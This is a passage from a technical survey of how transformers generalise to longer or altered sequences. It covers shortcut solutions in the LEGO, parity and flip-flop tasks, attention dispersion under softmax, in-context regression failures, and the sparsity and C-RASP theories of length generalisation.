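Starting with the right attention pattern was therefore not enough, because training changes the query and key matrices to fit the examples and can erase the pattern. The separate mask preserved the pattern better, although training could change the mask too.

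The drawback is that someone has to know the relevant connections beforehand, so the networks' success doesn't show that they could have found those connections themselves.

A mask may also fail to exclude a particular shortcut. For the rule that adds the last three values, a strict mask that admits only lags 1 to 3 would rule out the shortcut $2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$ in a one-layer network. In a two-layer network, the value at lag 4 could still reach the prediction through lag 2, because the position at lag 2 can attend two steps back.

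## Whether the solution holds on longer and altered sequences

Ma and colleagues used a mask to keep a network's attention on the connections a task needs, and the network then did better on unseen inputs. This suggests that a network that reads the determining positions and applies the rule should also be right on longer or unusual sequences, and that a network with a shortcut should fail there. Both predictions have exceptions, so all four combinations of solution type and outcome occur.

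| Solution | Right on the new sequences | Wrong on some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the determining positions | Updating a parity bit from the previous state and the next input | Recalling the last bit written to memory |
| Uses another computation | Applying an equivalent recurrence at longer lags | Counting minus signs instead of following a chain |

The new sequences in this section all have a correct answer. They are longer than the training sequences, contain symbols in different proportions, or break the rule once and then follow it again.

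### Counting minus signs

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, studied a task called LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations). Each input defines a chain of variables in shuffled order, such as

a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = +b

The network has to output the value of every variable, 1 or −1. The intended solution follows the chain from a to get b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. A quicker way to find d, the end of the chain, is to count all the minus signs. Each one flips the value, so d is 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. The end of the chain is easy to find because its variable appears only once, while the others appear twice.

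Zhang and colleagues trained two 12-layer transformers, BERT and ALBERT (which applies the same layer repeatedly), from random weights on chains of 12 variables. In both, accuracy on the last variable rose before accuracy on almost all the others. A network that followed the chain would probably learn the last variable last, so Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks counted minus signs. This is plausible, but they did not look for the count inside the networks.

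The network's accuracy fell on an early variable it had already learned as its accuracy on the last variable rose. Later, accuracy on the last variable also fell, then recovered along with accuracy on the other variables. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training replaced the shortcut with a solution for the whole chain.

To measure the harm the shortcut does, they trained some networks on the values of the first five variables and others on those plus the last, then tested both on all 12. Every input had 12 clauses in random order, so the test required more reasoning steps but used no new text positions. The networks also trained on the last variable did worse on the variables just beyond the fifth, despite having received more information in training. The count gives only the last variable's value, so miscounting does not explain these errors. Learning the shortcut seems to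 have interfered with learning to follow the chain.

Small changes to the input would make the count itself give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues list four such changes, but they did not run networks on them. Each of their examples contains two minus signs, so the count always gives 1.

| Change | Example | Following the clauses | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated clause | a = +1; b = −a; b = −a | b is −1 | 1 |
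| Redundant clause | a = +1; b = +a; c = −a; c = −b | c is −1 | 1 |
| Two branches | a = +1; b = −a; c = −a | b and c are −1 | 1 |
| Two separate chains | a = +1; b = +1; c = −a; d = −b | c and d are −1 | 1 |

Networks that started from weights pretrained on ordinary text did not learn the last variable early, and pretrained BERT generalised to more of the chain. Much of this benefit came from two attention patterns, one linking identical tokens and one linking neighbouring tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained two heads in each layer of a new network to produce these patterns on random tokens. This gave much of the same improvement, and the network also did not learn the last variable early. Following the chain requires these links, so in this task attention to the relevant positions accompanied better generalisation.

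### Counts that training did not cover

Liu and colleagues observed a more direct failure to count when transformers simulated the parity automaton, reporting after each bit whether the number of 1s so far was odd. The transformers were over 99% accurate on random bits with equal shares of 0s and 1s. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from half and was lower on sequences whose number of 1s was rare in training.

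In a sequence of 100 random bits, the number of 1s lies between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. If four out of five bits are 1s, the number is around 80, which practically never occurs in the training data.

Counting the 1s works at any length, but in Liu and colleagues' construction an ordinary feedforward network must store whether each possible count is odd or even. Periodic activation functions, such as sine, would avoid this. A network that updates its state after each bit has only four cases to learn, one for each combination of two states and two inputs.

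Longer sequences also contain new counts, and accuracy dropped sharply on these sequences. Unfamiliar position numbers caused part of the drop. When Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions during training so that it covered all the positions used in the test, the network did better on long sequences but still made errors. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one input at a time, had perfect accuracy in all these tests.

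### Shortcuts that stay correct

A formula with fixed lags does not have this problem. The shortcut $2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$ follows from the rule that adds the last three values, so it is exact from the fifth item onward in any valid sequence. Modulo 127, there are 16,129 possible pairs of values at lags 1 and 4, however long the sequence is. To handle longer sequences, a network that has learned the formula for these pairs only needs to keep finding the values at those two lags from new positions.

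The generator models' bit copying, which also follows from the rule, likewise held for new multipliers and increments.

The rule and the shortcut can give different predictions after a value is altered. Suppose the sequence starts 1, 2, 3, 6, and the next value is 12 instead of 11. If the sequence then continues by the rule of adding the last three values, the following values are 21, 39 and 72. The shortcut gets only the first of these wrong. It predicts 2·12 − 2 = 22, then 2·21 − 3 = 39 and 2·39 − 6 = 72.

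The delay limits how long such errors can last. A shortcut with delay $d$ combines the rule at the current step with the rule at the previous $d$ steps, so a single violation can affect at most the next $d$ predictions. After that, the shortcut is exact again. The order-3 shortcut $16q_{t-2} + 81q_{t-6}$ would be wrong three times, and one with delay 13 could be wrong up to 13 times.

LEGO may also have a shortcut that works on longer chains. Zhang and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on chains of up to 20 variables, with the last six excluded from training. Generalisation to those six improved with the length of the chain, most clearly in pretrained BERT. Resolving one clause per layer would take 20 layers, so they suggest that the networks learned a method that needs fewer layers and still extends to longer chains.

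They did not identify the method, but the one Liu and colleagues use to prove their result about shallow solutions would be suitable. It combines steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. In LEGO, two minus signs combine into a plus, and five rounds of pairing cover 32 steps. A network that works this way can be right about every variable without following the chain one step at a time.

### One bit to remember

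In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), the same researchers, Liu, Ash and colleagues, then studied a task where a single earlier bit gives the answer. Each sequence is made of instructions, each followed by a bit, as in "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0". The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i means that the next bit should be ignored, and r reads the memory. The bit after r must equal the one most recently written, here 0.

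In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and the rest were evenly split between writes and reads. The tests used sparse sequences with 98% "ignore" and dense ones with 10%. This changes how far back the network has to look for the most recent write. For a read late in a training sequence, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions was a write is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. In the sparse sequences it is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%.

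The transformers seemed to learn the task perfectly on sequences like those in training but made occasional errors on both test sets. The error rate varied greatly between random starts, and even within a single training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

Limited memory cannot be the only cause. A network that used only the most recent tokens would fail on the sparse sequences, but the transformers got most of those right. Such a network would also have no trouble with the dense sequences, because the last write is usually close.

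Liu and colleagues tried many remedies on 10,625 transformers. Adding a training penalty for diffuse attention reduced errors by about a factor of ten but did not eliminate them. Training on a mixture of sparse, dense and intermediate sequences worked much better than using more data of the original kind, training longer or using a larger network. Even so, only 6 of 25 networks trained on the mixture made no detectable errors.

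Attention maps from a simpler version of the task show why sharper attention was not enough. Some heads attended almost entirely to the latest write, as intended. Others attended just as sharply but sometimes to an earlier write, much like the string-reversal heads that attended to the wrong character in longer strings.

The maps cover only a few networks, so the errors in the main experiment may not all come from the intended solution. In the full task, the bit after the last write is the correct answer, but the bit after the last read is also correct if no write has followed it. A network could therefore copy either bit, and the error rates don't show which one it used.

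### What happens to the top weight

Attention can also miss the right item because there are too many others. In Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, the argument starts from the fact that softmax gives every item some weight. Let $\delta$ be the spread, the difference between the highest and lowest scores. With $n$ items, no weight can exceed

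$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

A head reaches this limit when one item has the highest score and all the others have the lowest. If $\delta$ stays below some fixed value as $n$ grows, every weight must shrink towards zero. Veličković and colleagues prove that $\delta$ has such a bound in any transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous feedforward layers.

In Gemma 2B, a language model, the measured spread on a code file of about 4,000 tokens averaged 5.69 over the attention heads, with a maximum of 14.78. The table gives the largest possible attention weight for each of these two values.

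| Number of items | Spread 5.69 | Spread 14.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |

Once the other items hold nearly all the attention, making the sequence ten times longer cuts the largest weight to about a tenth. With the average spread, the other items hold more than half of the attention beyond about 300 items, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 items cuts the largest possible weight to about an eighth. The sharpest head is hardly affected even at 100,000 items. In the larger Gemma 7B, the spread reached 32.74, large enough that one item could keep most of the attention among a hundred trillion. The proof implies that attention must eventually disperse, but not that it does so at sequence lengths anyone uses.

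Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set, using sets of up to 16 items. Accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 81.3% at 256, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, and attention went from sharp to nearly uniform.

They then made the softmax sharper whenever attention was diffuse. Accuracy at 1,024 items rose from 53.8% to 57.7%, but at 16,384 it was still only 14.0%. This is partly because the largest item did not always get the highest score, and sharper attention can't correct a wrong ranking. Larger sets probably make ranking errors more likely, because they contain more items close to the maximum.

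Earlier researchers had proposed another remedy, multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length. The numerator $e^\delta$ then becomes $n^\delta$. With a spread of $\delta = 2$, the largest possible weight is 99% for 100 items and 99.9% for 1,000, so longer sequences no longer dilute it.

Diluted attention did not harm the balanced bracket networks, but it is a problem when a head has to pick out one item and the contributions of the others don't cancel out.

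### Attention that narrows instead

In-context regression shows the opposite change. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Naim, Bolte and Asher gave transformers a list of inputs $x_i$ with the values $g(x_i)$ of an unknown polynomial $g$, and the network had to predict $g(x)$ for a new input $x$. The values had no noise, so when $g$ is a straight line, any two examples with different inputs determine the answer.

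In training, the inputs and the polynomial's coefficients lay between −1 and 1. A network trained on straight lines had a mean squared error of 0.000009 on new lines from the same range. The error rose to 0.62 when the coefficients ranged from −3 to 3, and to 27 when they ranged from −10 to 10. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 44 on that widest range. Ordinary least-squares regression is exact on all three ranges.

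In a related test, Naim and colleagues kept the examples within the training range but drew the new input from a wider range. They measured how widely attention was spread using the effective context size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. It equals the number of positions when attention is uniform and 1 when all attention is on one position. In the first layer, the average effective context size fell to about 1.8 when the new input ranged from −9 to 9.

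The model could still gather the two inputs and two values needed to fit a line, even though this average seems too low. The average is over heads, each of which could attend to different tokens, and later layers can gather more context.

Attempts to flatten the attention also suggest that its narrowness was not the main cause of the failure under the shift. Flattening it in a trained network did not restore accuracy, and reduced it further when the shift was large. Networks trained from the start with flatter attention, or with alternatives to softmax, still failed.

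The network's final normalisation step explains part of the failure, because it limits how large a prediction can be. A network trained without this step was just as accurate on data like its training data, but its error still rose to 36 with coefficients between −10 and 10. Multiplying all the example values by a constant should multiply the prediction by the same constant, but it did not in either network. Both networks had the right examples and used them well within the training range, but they had not learned a regression method that works at other scales, so their failure is not a clear case of an intended solution breaking down.

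### Tasks that depend on a few nearby tokens

The intended solution can also hold on longer and altered sequences. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to write out each state of the parity automaton and biased its attention towards recent positions. The next state then depends on only two tokens. This network stayed perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual proportions of 1s.

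A later theory gives conditions under which such success should occur. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, consider sequences in which $k$ tokens determine the target and all other tokens are independent random noise. The relevant positions can vary, but $k$ is the same at every length. Their idealised transformer assigns a score to each set $S$ of $k$ positions, instead of to single positions:

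$$h(x) = \sum_S \frac{e^{g_0(S,\,x_S)}}{\sum_{S'} e^{g_0(S',\,x_{S'})}}\; g_1(x_S)$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the tokens at those positions, $g_0$ is the score, and $g_1$ is the prediction from $x_S$ alone. With $k = 1$, this is an attention head with a fixed query.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Some function of this form has an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ at every length.
- The learner finds the function with the lowest expected error on lengths from $L/2$ to $L$.
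- Scores depend only on the distances between positions, and the relevant tokens lie within a window no longer than $L/4$.
- The relevant tokens appear in similar places at different lengths. A factor $\eta$ measures how far this is from being true.

The error at a longer length $\bar{L}$ is then at most $\eta_L\,\eta_{\bar{L}}\,L\,\bar{L}^2\,\varepsilon$. Golowich and colleagues show that generalisation can fail if any one of the main assumptions is dropped.

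If an exact solution exists, $\varepsilon$ is zero and so is the error on longer sequences. Otherwise the bound gives little information about that error. When the relevant window is equally likely to be anywhere, $\eta$ equals the length, so going from 50 to 500 tokens multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $50^2 \cdot 500^3$, or about 300 billion. Golowich and colleagues did not try to make the bound tight. The theorem is more useful for identifying which properties of a task matter than for predicting error rates.

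Their experiments with real transformers are consistent with this interpretation. In one task, the answer is the parity of the bits picked out by special markers. Networks trained on sequences of at most 50 tokens with up to 8 marked bits were nearly perfect at 500 tokens. Networks trained with up to 10 or 12 marked bits were nearly perfect at the training lengths but did worse on long sequences when many bits were marked. With more marked bits than in training, accuracy fell quickly even on short sequences, just as the parity networks had failed on unfamiliar counts.

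In another experiment, networks wrote the running parity of a sequence after every one, two, three or four bits. Writing it less often shortens the output but makes each written value depend on more tokens. The networks that wrote it after every bit generalised best to longer sequences, so the number of tokens each prediction depended on mattered more than the length of the output.

All of these networks handled position in a non-standard way. For the marked bits, Golowich and colleagues skipped some position numbers during training so that the network was also trained on large ones. For the running parity, they gave related tokens the same position number, which brings distant tokens close together. They also used shared position numbers on chains of variable assignments, similar to those in LEGO, and had the network write out each step. The network generalised well up to three times the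 training length, but much less well without the shared position numbers or the written steps.

### Why the number of positions is not enough

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had used a different criterion in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They described tasks by short programs in a language called C-RASP, which can count the earlier positions with some property, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. A program can also use positions that repeat periodically, but it can use exact distances only within a fixed neighbourhood.

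Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner will generalise on any task with such a program. The learner chooses nearly the simplest transformer that exactly fits every input up to length $n/2$, using a measure of simplicity that also penalises attention between distant positions. Once $n$ is large enough, this transformer is right at every length up to $n$. The proof assumes that attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the length, and it doesn't establish how large $n$ has to be. Ordinary training has no such penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect.

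In one study, ordinary transformers were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. Across 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, success correlated with whether a program existed for the task, but not with the number of relevant positions.

| Task | Items that give the answer | C-RASP program | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two symbols is more frequent | all | yes | yes |
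| Whether the number of 1s is even | all | no | no |
| Whether the last symbol other than a filler is b | one | no | no |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | one per output | yes | yes |
| Copying a string with repeated symbols | one per output | no | no |

The third task is a simple form of the flip-flop task, with two kinds of write instruction and a filler to ignore. Repeated symbols explain the contrast between the two copying tasks. A network can copy by searching the original string for the symbol it has just written and then writing the one that follows. If the symbol just written occurs twice in the string, the search no longer identifies a single place, and the network needs exact positions over long distances.

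The two theories are compatible. The flip-flop task needs only one earlier bit, but that bit can be any distance away, which violates Golowich and colleagues' condition that the relevant tokens lie close together. Their theorem doesn't cover comparing frequencies, which involves every position, but this doesn't imply that models must fail on such tasks.

For recurrences, both theories favour the rule and its shortcuts equally. The rule adds the values at lags 1 to 3, and one shortcut combines those at lags 1 and 4. Both use a few nearby positions, and either should still work on longer sequences once a network has learned it exactly.

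Neither theory predicts whether a network will learn the rule or the shortcut, because each assumes conditions in which the two don't compete. In Golowich and colleagues' sequences, the irrelevant tokens are independent noise, so they can't provide a shortcut to the answer. Huang and colleagues' learner fits every possible input up to half the maximum length, including sequences that break the rule, for which the rule and the shortcut give different answers. Training only on valid recurrences excludes such sequences.
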